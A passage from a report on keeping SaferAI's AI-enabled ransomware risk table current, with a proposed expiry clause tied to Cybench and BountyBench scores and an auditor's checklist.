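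Total ransom payments are a better check on the baseline. SaferAI scaled up its groups' income to cover the roughly 3,000 people it thought were working in ransomware, and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million for 2024. If the total for 2026 is several times higher, the organiser should reopen the estimates for the number of groups, their attempts and the size of ransoms.

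### Whether SaferAI has updated the table

SaferAI doesn't seem to have redone the ransomware table. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, still described the 2025 models, with Cybench and BountyBench as the main indicators. SaferAI has said it is working on adding other evidence, such as cyber ranges and incident records, and on applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

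Jackson and colleagues treat updating as an open problem for the whole field. Modellers could build changes in attack and defence into the model, which would mean estimating many more quantities, or they could keep the model simple and update or replace it often. People at their workshop worried that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

### An expiry clause for this table

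SaferAI could have published the table with a clause like this:

1. The table's age counts from the experts' final answers, which they gave no later than October 2025. The rows for the 3rd and 11th Cybench puzzles and the 3rd BountyBench task are valid for twelve months. Every other row is valid for twelve months or for half the time that forecasters expect models to take to reach it, whichever is shorter.
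2. To find a row, users take the share of tested tasks that a model solves on single attempts, multiply it by 42 for Cybench or 47 for BountyBench, and round down to the nearest row. They use the best model that attackers can get.
3. The table's owner checks system cards and leaderboards on the first of each month and whenever a leading developer releases a model. If three months pass without a BountyBench score for the best model, the owner pays for a test.
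4. If any model reaches 80% of the highest possible score on either benchmark, the owner starts a new elicitation within a week for the quantities that depend on it. The best model must score no more than 25% on the replacement benchmark.
5. The owner starts a review within a week if a model reaches the row below one that no model has yet reached, if an open-weight model reaches a new row, if researchers document a new method of attack, or if an official count of attacks doubles. The owner also runs the whole risk model every quarter with the latest figures, and starts a review if total damage has doubled or halved. Reviewers have four weeks, after which any row they haven't confirmed expires.
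6. Users may rely on an expired row to add a safeguard but not to remove one.
7. The owner sets aside $12,500 for one review and one elicitation. Someone who doesn't pay for them decides whether an event meets a trigger. Any change to this clause applies only to the next table.

### A checklist for an auditor

- Find the date of the experts' final answers, and work out how old the table was when the company last relied on it.
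- Look up the best model's score in its developer's system card, note how many tasks the testers ran, and work out the row independently.
- Compare the task named in each row with the full difficulty ranking. In the 2025 table, this would have caught the LibreChat discrepancy.
- Ask when somebody last ran a current model on each benchmark.
- For every trigger that has gone off, compare the date of the event with the date on which work began.
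- Pick a probability from the company's safety documents and trace it back to a row that is still valid.
- Check that the owner still has the money for the next elicitation.
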